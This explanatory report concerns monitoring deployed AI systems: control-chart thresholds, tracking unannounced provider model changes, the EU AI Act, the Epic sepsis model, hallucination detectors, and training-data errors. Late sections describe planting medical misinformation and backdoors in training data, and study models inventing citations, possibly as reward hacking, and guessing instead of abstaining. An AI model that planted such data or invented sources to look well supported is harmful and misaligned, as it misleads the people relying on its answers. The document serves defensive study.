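The control chart is the standard tool for a figure that staff track every day, such as the override rate. It has a centre line at the usual value and limits on either side, traditionally three standard deviations away. If the figure follows a normal distribution and nothing has changed, a point falls outside the limits 0.27% of the time. *Applying normalized p-control charts for early detection of local COVID-19 outbreaks* expresses this as one false alarm in about 370 observations.

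Suppose the staff of a hospital handle 500 AI outputs a day and normally override 2% of them, or 10. The standard deviation of the daily rate is √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 500), or about 0.63 percentage points. An upper limit three standard deviations above the normal rate is therefore about 3.9%, and the alarm goes off at 20 overrides. If the model deteriorates and staff override 3% of its outputs, or about 15 a day, the count will still be below 20 on most days, and the alarm will take about eight days on average to go off.

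The hospital could lower the limit to two standard deviations, or 17 overrides. It would then catch the deterioration in about three days, but when nothing was wrong it would get a false alarm about every 39 days instead of every 320. Any limit involves this trade-off, and only more data or a better signal would improve both numbers.

False alarms also add up across charts. A team that watches 20 unrelated figures a day with three-sigma limits should expect a false alarm every 18 or 19 days, and people who have chased several of them may respond more slowly to the next one.

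Some organisations write fixed thresholds into a plan. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, includes an example in which staff review the model every quarter and revalidate it if the share of patients with the condition shifts by more than 10% or if its AUROC falls below 0.72. (AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) Such thresholds are useful mainly because someone commits to them before there are bad results to explain away. Rao and colleagues found no settled practice. Participants in their workshops were still asking how to set baselines and "deviation thresholds", and one said it was unclear what the plan is once somebody detects an anomaly.

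### When the provider changes the model

The insurer's assistant may answer each question by sending it over the internet to a language model that another company runs. That company can change the model between questions without telling anyone.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often this seems to happen. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every candidate token a probability. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints (particular models at particular providers) every hour for more than four months and asked for one token in reply.

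The probabilities vary even when the model is the same, partly because other users' requests affect the computation. The researchers averaged 24 readings for each token, compared them with the averages from the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference across tokens. They reported a change only if this difference was above 1.0, which corresponds to probabilities shifting by a typical factor of about 2.7, and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The usual threshold of three standard deviations would have produced about a dozen false alarms a day even with well-behaved data, because checking 189 endpoints hourly makes 4,536 tests a day.

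Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download them. Nobody outside the providers can confirm the count. When the researchers asked about some of the earlier changes, two providers didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details, though one of those two said it makes changes regularly.

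At GPT-4.1 prices, the method costs $0.14 a year per endpoint, against $146 and $332 for the two alternatives tested, so cost is no reason to skip it. Availability is a bigger obstacle, because the method needs token probabilities and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such models, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the output text. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two next tokens, since a tiny change in the model can then change which token is more likely.

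The insurer cannot tell from either method whether the answers got worse. To check, it needs a fixed set of test questions with known correct answers, which it can run every morning and after any alarm. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes blocking an update until it passes such tests. This works if the deployer chooses when to switch versions, but if the provider has already swapped the model, the tests can only show afterwards whether the answers got worse.

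*Test Before You Deploy* cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, "without any version change". But Chauvin and colleagues say the research explicitly compared different versions. On their reading, it is good evidence that an upgrade can break an application, but no evidence of a secret upgrade.

### Post-market monitoring under the AI Act

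The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must set up a monitoring system that is proportionate to the risks and based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the AI system interacts with other AI systems. The data may come from deployers or elsewhere, but the duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police and other law enforcement deployers.

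Article 72 doesn't specify which figures to track, how often, or what should trigger an alarm. The original Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. That deadline leaves providers of stand-alone systems three months before the high-risk rules apply. The insurer's two systems appear to fall outside the high-risk list, so it would have to ask for similar monitoring in its contracts.

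The article is meant to let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, including the accuracy requirement in Article 15. This requires more than looking for drift, because a stable system can still be inaccurate.

### Wrong from the first day

Drift measures and control charts compare current measurements with a baseline. If the system was already failing when someone recorded the baseline, that failure counts as normal.

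Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, a US maker of hospital record software, released a model that scored every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A University of Michigan team later checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, using an alert threshold of 6. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18%, but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not promptly given antibiotics.

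The University of Michigan team measured an AUROC of 0.63 for the Epic Sepsis Model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes. The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so some of the model's apparent accuracy probably came from the suspicions of the doctors it was meant to warn.

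In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted a sepsis model's alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. In each of the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 9% or 10% of patients had an alert, so a control chart of that percentage would have looked normal.

Three weeks after the first COVID-19 cases, the share had risen to 21%. Alerts per day had risen by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. According to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses raised the problem. Monitoring alert volume would have caught this surge, but some of the increase may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. Alert volume had also looked normal earlier, while the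 model was missing most of the cases it was meant to detect.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, higher than the old version's at every site and broadly in line with Epic's own figures. Alerts may have somewhat inflated these results by prompting doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis, though sepsis rates didn't rise after the switch. False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with alerts had sepsis.

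The threshold needed to catch that 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more patients than it expected, and its charts would stay flat from the first day. More than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

The same applies to the insurer's assistant. If it has given 200 false answers a day since its launch, 200 is its baseline, and the insurer will find them only by checking the content of its answers.

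## Detecting hallucinations in responses

A detector has to check what each answer states to find the 200 false answers that the insurer's assistant gives each day. It can check the answer against documents or official records, other answers from the same model, the model's internal activations, or a second model's verdict. These methods need different kinds of access and miss different errors.

### Checking claims against documents

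A grounding check suits the insurer's assistant because the policy wording answers most customers' questions. Suppose the assistant writes, "Your policy covers flood damage up to £50,000, and you have 60 days to report it." Software first splits this into three claims, one each about the coverage, the limit and the deadline. It then retrieves the policy passage most relevant to each claim, and a language model judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the policy gives customers only 30 days, the claim about the deadline fails and the system flags the answer.

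The check needs only text, so it works even if the insurer can't inspect the assistant's model. But errors can enter at every step. "We pay for a hotel if your home is uninhabitable" becomes false if the software drops the condition when it splits the answer into claims. A search that returns the wrong passage can make a true claim look unsupported. The check also covers only what the answer contains, so an answer that describes flood cover correctly but omits an exclusion for garden walls will pass.

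Small error rates add up across claims. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims and a typical answer contains five claims, it will flag about 5% of fully correct answers. The insurer also has to decide what to do with claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. Flagging them catches invented promises, but it also catches harmless advice, such as a suggestion to photograph the damage.

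The way a checker splits answers into claims also affects its published score. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of detectors and their benchmarks, explains that the splitting rules determine how many claims are counted. Two checkers that split differently can therefore report different percentages for the same text.

### Looking up citations and figures

Some statements can be checked against an exact record. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives the example of an answer that puts the Bank of Canada's policy rate at 4.25% when the central bank's latest data show 5.00%. A program can extract the figure, query the official source and flag the mismatch. The insurer could check a customer's excess or the status of a claim in the same way.

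Pesaranghader and Li do not measure how often such look-ups fail. Comparing two numbers is easy, so most failures probably come from extracting the wrong figure or querying the wrong record, such as last year's rate.

Citations are hard to verify because a legal database can confirm that a case exists and contains the quoted passage, but not that it supports the lawyer's argument. A real case cited for a point it did not decide will go undetected unless someone reads it or runs a grounding check.

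### Asking the same question several times

When there is no document or record to check a response against, a detector can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If they conflict, at least one of them is wrong. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes semantic entropy, a method that turns the amount of disagreement into a score.

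The detector first collects several answers to the same question (ten, in most of their experiments). It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer to a question about the capital of France. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is:

SE = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

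Suppose the insurer's system asks ten times whether a policy covers flood damage to a garden shed. Six answers state that it does, three that it doesn't, and one that it does only if the shed has a concrete base. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, and ten with the same meaning would score 0. The insurer would choose a threshold and flag every answer that scores above it.

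This version counts answers and needs only their text. Farquhar and colleagues' main version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but the two performed similarly. In 2024 the method's average AUROC was 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. Those models are all old now, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities don't show. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a small model answers a multiple-choice question with "D" and gives that token a probability of almost 1, although the correct answer is B. Five repeated answers are D, A, B, D and C, which give a semantic entropy of 1.33 nats.

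Software that detects hallucinations by grouping answers by meaning can separate answers that belong together. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. Farquhar and colleagues' software put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer.

Long answers also need extra work, because two correct replies may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues split a long answer into claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions to the model again, which multiplies the computation required. Even for short answers, taking ten samples of each would mean 100,000 extra generations a day for the insurer.

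### Falsehoods that repeat

If all ten answers wrongly state that the policy covers the shed, they form one group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method targets errors that vary arbitrarily from one answer to the next and doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, drew 15 more answers to each question that a model had got wrong and checked whether the same error came back every time. With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy distinguished varying errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For errors that came back every time, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance.

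Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors or slightly more. Semantic entropy relies on that variation, so it will probably catch a smaller share of errors as models improve. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers on which all samples agreed were wrong.

Models make fewer errors when they reason, writing out intermediate steps before answering, but agreement between repeated answers is then worse at exposing the errors that remain. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two sizes of the same model, Qwen3, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. On one set of maths problems, it went from 30% to 49% for the larger model. Reasoning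 also reduced the share of problems on which the model was right less than half the time, from 37% to 14% on average. Althoubi tested maths and multiple-choice questions, so the size of the effect may differ for customer enquiries.

Another reason for the insurer to expect repeated errors is that its assistant will probably give the same wrong answer each time it retrieves the same outdated page.

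### Reading the model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether an answer is false. Researchers usually train it on activations from answers labeled true or false. The probe can then score a new answer without the model generating any others.

Some hallucination detectors are nearly perfect in laboratory tests. Probes in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 on the HaluEval-QA benchmark. Lee, Seo and Lim (*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, 2026) reached 0.952 with logistic regression. They found that most of the signal lay along a single direction in the activations, and that detection fell to chance when they removed that direction.

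These tests are easier than real use. Lee and colleagues worked with controlled pairs of examples. HaluEval's false answers were deliberately generated with a model, so a probe may partly learn to recognise errors of that kind. Belikova and Rykov warn that results on such artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more demanding comparison, testing 16 detectors on the same answers from four open models across 17 datasets. The results below are AUROCs for answers based on retrieved documents, the setting closest to the insurer's assistant.

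| Detector | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model's own rating of its answer | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Semantic entropy | Disagreement among five answers | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment version) | Contradictions between the main answer and five others | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
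| Perplexity | How improbable the answer's tokens were | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | A probe trained on labelled answers | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| MIND | A probe trained without labelled answers | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

A probe performed best for every model, but not always the same probe, and some of the other probes did worse than perplexity. Perplexity also takes very little extra compute, because the model already calculates the probabilities. But it isn't dependable across settings. In Althoubi's experiments with the same 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer probability pointed to a correct answer when reasoning was off and to an error when it was on.

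Probes have a clearer advantage on repeated errors. In Tan and colleagues' test with Llama 3.1 8B, a probe's AUROC fell from 0.92 on varying errors to 0.79 on repeated ones, a much smaller drop than semantic entropy's. Adding a probe that read a second model's activations raised the AUROC on repeated errors to 0.87. On questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.77 to 0.92 for probes and 0.58 for semantic entropy.

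Kim and colleagues found a related weakness in seven detectors that rely on signs of uncertainty. On average, these gave their highest hallucination scores to questions on which the model had openly expressed doubt, although such answers are the least likely to mislead anyone. When the researchers' prompts allowed "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the errors that the model still asserted confidently under every rewording. Detectors that read activations did best on these persistent errors. (Kim and colleagues call such errors "confabulations", while Farquhar and colleagues use that word for errors that vary.)

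The insurer's main obstacle is access. Its assistant may run on another company's model, and most such services return only text. The insurer could feed each answer to an open model and probe that one, but Belikova and Rykov point out that this replaces the original model's signal with a different one. A probe also depends on the version it was trained on, so an unannounced model change could make it unreliable. Even a working probe may not help to fix the answer. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that researchers could detect errors from activations but could not correct them by altering the activations.

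### Using a second model as judge

A deployer can also ask another language model whether an answer is false, which part is wrong and how to correct it. This needs no training data or access to the first model's internals.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 14 models as hallucination detectors. Their benchmark, HaluCheck, contains over 42,000 annotated examples in English and Chinese. For its main text test, language models altered true passages and answers by swapping names, changing numbers or adding invented details, so the researchers knew the original text and where each error was. The models being tested saw a mix of true and altered texts and could answer "uncertain".

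| Judge (English texts) | Spotting: accuracy | Locating: F1 | Correcting: share of located errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 73% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 60% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 47% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 43% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 62% | 28% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 24% | 21% |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, here for identifying the exact words that are wrong. Every judge was worse at locating errors than at noticing that a text contained one. The last column overstates how well the judges correct errors because it leaves out the errors they failed to locate. If GPT-5.4 located about 43% of the errors and corrected 64% of those, it corrected only about 27% overall. The same rough calculation gives 63% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A judge's proposed correction is therefore a weak basis for changing an answer automatically.

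Where a hallucination begins and ends in a response is partly a matter of convention. Belikova and Rykov examined 154 answers in which several people had marked the false parts. When they scored one person's marks against the majority of the others, the F1 was only 0.29 for exact matches and 0.65 for overlapping characters. HaluCheck reduces this problem by using a language model to judge whether two marks refer to the same error, so its low scores probably reflect mostly real failures.

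The accuracy column can also mislead, because an "uncertain" verdict earns half a point. A judge that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-5 Mini scored only 65% on the English texts, but it answered "uncertain" for 56% of them. Its figures imply that it was right about 84% of the time when it gave a definite verdict, compared with 75% for GPT-5.4.

The answer "uncertain" was more useful on a separate set of 500 English descriptions of nonexistent people, places and events. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "uncertain" for 93% of them and "false" for the other 7%, so it accepted none as true. A deployer that treated "uncertain" as a pass would have let that 93% through.

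The judges in these tests had no reference documents and relied on what they had learned in training. When Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen3 models web search results, spotting, locating and correcting hallucinations all improved. For the insurer, documents are essential because general knowledge doesn't include the deadline in one customer's policy.

The choice of judge matters too, since a model that checks its own answers may repeat its own mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time. In their tests of verifiers for a probe, a larger model from a different family helped most. Such a model also seems a sensible choice of judge, though they didn't test that directly.

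Judges did worse on the records of AI agents, where the error might be an invented tool setting or a misread result. The best accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, and most judges were close to 50% in Chinese. Flawed test items may explain some of this. People who checked a sample found that 84% of the planted errors in the Chinese agent records were valid, compared with 98% in the texts.

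HaluCheck's errors are artificial, but its ranking of judges seems informative for text. Across the 14 models, accuracy on English texts correlated at 0.95 with accuracy on naturally occurring errors. For agent records the correlation was only 0.17, although other measures agreed better. Two models fine-tuned on HaluCheck's examples improved on the benchmark but got worse on outside tests of English text and agents.

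### How often models hallucinate

HaluCheck and OpenHalDet measure how well detectors find errors, not how often models make them. About half of HaluCheck's main test texts contain an error because the researchers inserted one. The insurer can't use either benchmark to judge whether 2% is a normal rate for an assistant like its own.

A published hallucination rate applies to the questions, documents and instructions used in the test. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the relevant passages from their models because the models made too few errors to study when given them. When Kim and colleagues added a prompt inviting the model to answer "I don't know", the share of wrongly answered questions on which the model was always confident and never right fell from 36% to 4%. Qiu and colleagues found relatively high error rates for numbers and dates, which are common in insurance answers.

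The insurer should therefore measure its own rate. If staff checked 1,000 randomly chosen answers against the policy documents and found 20 false ones, the estimate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.3% to 3.1%. They would need to choose the answers before looking at any detector's flags. A sample of flagged answers would greatly overstate the rate, and a sample of complaints would miss mistakes that customers never noticed.

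### 650 flags and 40 missed errors

Suppose the insurer installs a detector that flags 80% of hallucinated answers (its recall) and 5% of correct answers (its false-alarm rate). A day's answers would then divide as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Correct answers | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | **650** | **9,350** | **10,000** |

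If 200 of 10,000 answers are false, a detector that flags 80% of false answers and 5% of correct ones will flag 160 false answers and 490 correct ones. Its precision is 160 ÷ 650, or about 25%, so about three out of four flags are false alarms. Precision is this low because correct answers outnumber false ones by 49 to 1. On a benchmark where half the answers are false, the same detector would have a precision of 94%. A buyer who sees only that figure will badly underestimate the number of false alarms.

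Because precision is low, if the assistant automatically withheld every flagged answer, 490 customers a day would not receive a correct answer. To make half the flags correct at the same recall, the insurer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1.6%.

The assumed detector is better than most of those in OpenHalDet. Its 80% recall with 5% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores of correct and false answers follow bell curves of equal width. SAPLMA's AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B is 0.78. Under the same assumption, a detector with that AUROC and 5% false alarms would catch only about 29% of false answers, or 58 of the 200. A grounding check against accurate policy documents may do much better, but neither OpenHalDet nor HaluCheck tests one, so the insurer would have to test one on its own answers.

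Adding a second detector means choosing whether to reduce missed false answers or false alarms. Suppose the second detector is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated. If an answer were flagged when either detector flagged it, the pair would catch 192 false answers but also flag about 956 correct ones. If both had to flag it, false alarms would fall to about 25, but the pair would catch only 128 false answers. Real detectors tend to make mistakes on some of the same answers, so the gains would be smaller in practice.

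With the single detector, someone has to decide which of the 650 flagged answers a person should read. The 40 false answers it missed have already reached customers, along with 9,310 correct ones. A person checking unflagged answers at random would have to read about 230 to find a false one.

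## Finding errors in training data and reference documents

One outdated page can produce the same false answer hundreds of times, so correcting the page often takes less work than flagging each answer. Four kinds of data problem lead to false output. Training examples can be false or mislabeled. A fact can be true but appear too rarely for the model to learn it. Someone can plant false text. Retrieved reference documents can be out of date or contradict each other. Mislabeled examples are the main risk for the insurer's claims model, while its assistant is exposed to all four problems.

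### Wrong labels

The claims model learned from past claims that staff had labelled "honest" or "fraudulent". These include honest claims that the insurer wrongly recorded as fraud, so the next version of the model will learn to flag similar claims as fraudulent.

Rechecking every old file would cost too much. Analysts can instead look for claims on which a model confidently disagrees with the label, a method known as confident learning:

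1. Split the claims into five parts, train a model on four of them and score the fifth. Repeat until every claim has a score from a model that never saw its label. (A model that had seen a wrong label might simply have memorised it.)
2. Average the scores of the claims that carry each label. Suppose claims labelled fraudulent have an average fraud probability of 0.40.
3. List every claim labelled honest that scores at least 0.40 for fraud, then do the same in the other direction.
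4. Have a person reopen the listed files.

The average is a better cut-off than a fixed 0.5 because fraud is rare, and a model may give even obvious fraud a fairly low probability.

The list will include both mislabeled claims and unusual claims that are labeled correctly, so deleting everything on it would remove some of the most useful training examples. The method also fails when labels are consistently wrong. If handlers marked every claim from one postcode as suspicious, the model will have learned that pattern and its predictions will match those labels. To find such errors, the insurer would need people to relabel a random sample of files without seeing the original decision.

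### Facts that appear only once

A language model's training text has no such labels, but it contains false statements that models can repeat. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that removing every false statement would still not end hallucination. Their account covers both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, and post-training, in which developers refine its behaviour.

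A language model gives every possible statement a probability, so one can use it to sort statements into true and false by counting those above a cut-off as true. In their pretraining argument, Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate in this sorting, minus two corrections. One correction is small if there are many more wrong answers than right ones. The other is small if the model is calibrated, which here means that statements above the cut-off are about as common in its output as in the training text.

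A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the researchers derive a simpler rule, which extends one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The model's hallucination rate will be at least roughly the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, which they call the singleton rate.

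Suppose the training text contains ten statements about birthdays. Four give Ada's, four give Ben's, one gives Cleo's and one gives Dev's. Two of the ten statements give a birthday that appears only once, so the singleton rate is 20%. A statistical argument by Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next birthday to come up belongs to someone the text never mentioned. The model has no reason to prefer any date for that person, so any date it names will almost certainly be wrong.

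Ten statements are far too few for the theorem itself, because it subtracts a margin for chance. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, its guaranteed minimum is about 8% for a million statements and 18% for a hundred million.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using very simple language models trained on facts about films. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate rose as the theory predicts, but only half as steeply as the singleton rate alone would suggest, partly because calibration also got worse. The singleton rate therefore poorly predicts how often a particular model will be wrong.

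### Scoring that rewards guessing

A model that always answers "I don't know" never hallucinates, and it avoids the bound because it is badly calibrated. Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that this hasn't fully happened because of the benchmarks developers compete on. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy on them because a guess might earn a point.

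In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard against wrong answers. They had four 2025 models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would therefore rank the model lower with the safeguard than without it.

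They propose stating the penalty for an error in the question itself. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses *L* points and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). With a penalty of 9, that threshold is 90%. When the questions stated the scoring, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty tested. The insurer could grade its own test questions this way, with a heavy penalty for false statements about cover and a light one for errors about office hours.

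### Objections to the theory

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, object that hallucinations come from the design of the models. They argue that a language model tracks which words go together and cannot detect when it has run out of facts, so better scoring can change how it responds but not fix the underlying problem. They conclude that only an external check can stop false answers. OpenAI, by contrast, argues in *Why language models hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. The 2026 experiment supports OpenAI up to a point, since all four models abstained more often as the stated reward for abstaining rose. But they were still overconfident. At penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to everything.

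Xu and colleagues showed mathematically that no language model can be free of hallucination on all possible inputs, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises. Their result doesn't establish how often models make errors on the questions customers ask. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that basic limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination, and that scoring adds to it. This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far.

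Rarity also can't explain every error. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, yet models have often invented references to them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong one of two similar scientists, even though they answered questions about the relevant facts correctly when asked separately. In one everyday example, a person wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away, and many models advise walking. The models have often seen short distances paired with walking and miss that the car has to come too, so more data about car washes might not help.

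The claim about incentives is harder to prove. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared open models before and after post-training and found that the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained models but not, overall, in the models without post-training. This is consistent with the idea that training rewards answers that look well supported. But Naboulsi had predicted that the increase would be concentrated where the incentive to invent a source was strongest, and it was not. The models may also just have been following the instruction to cite something. A proper test would have to change the rewards during training.

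### Removing duplicates

Developers routinely remove repeated text from training data. Software gives each document a fingerprint to find exact copies and compares overlapping runs of words to find near-copies. Removing the repeats stops a false story that hundreds of websites copied from counting hundreds of times. It also keeps test questions out of the training data, where they would inflate test results. For the same reason, the insurer should look for claims that staff entered twice.

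Removing repeated true statements can increase hallucination, though. If the four statements of Ada's birthday were copies of one article, and Ben's were copies of another, deduplication would leave one statement per person and every fact would be a singleton. When Miao and Kearns instead repeated as little as 5% of the training examples, hallucination fell by up to 40% with no loss of accuracy. They conclude that developers should not remove duplicates indiscriminately. A sensible compromise would be to remove copies of unchecked text and repeat facts that someone has verified.

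Avoiding rare facts altogether would also have a drawback. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, found that models trained on more one-off facts made more correct discoveries in materials science and genomics. An insurer's assistant doesn't need to make discoveries, so caution about rare facts is the better choice for this use.

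### Planted text

People can also add false text to training data deliberately. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated such an attack and found that replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. The corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital that relied on those scores to choose a model would not have detected the problem.

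Sampling is unlikely to find text this rare. If one page in 100,000 is false, a random check of 1,000 pages has a 1% chance of including a false page. Checking the output worked better. Alber and colleagues compared the models' statements with a database of medical relationships and caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though judging by their figures, about one flag in five was a false alarm.

A larger training set may not dilute the effect of bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that an attacker needs roughly the same small number of poisoned documents however much clean data surrounds them. The study tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. Planted facts may behave differently, but the result is a good reason not to assume that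 a tiny percentage of bad data is harmless.

The insurer can't screen the text used to train a model it buys, but it can control its own document store. If a page in the store is altered, the model receives the altered page with every question it is relevant to. The insurer should let only named staff add or change documents, and have software check that each file's fingerprint matches that of the approved version before the assistant can retrieve it. It should also keep customers' uploads and public web pages out of the store.

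### Outdated and contradictory documents

Pesaranghader and Li point out that retraining a model is a poor remedy for outdated information and that letting it retrieve current documents is more effective. Fine-tuning on new facts is also risky. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which it first lowered hallucination rates and later raised them. But retrieval makes whoever maintains the documents responsible for keeping the information up to date, and the model may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

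Each document needs an owner, a version number, a start date and an expiry or review date. The insurer can't delete every old version, because a customer who bought a policy in 2024 may still be covered by the 2024 wording. The assistant should look up which version applies to that customer and search only that one. The insurer should also remove expired marketing pages from the store. If the assistant searches a separate copy of the website, taking a page off the site won't remove it from that copy.

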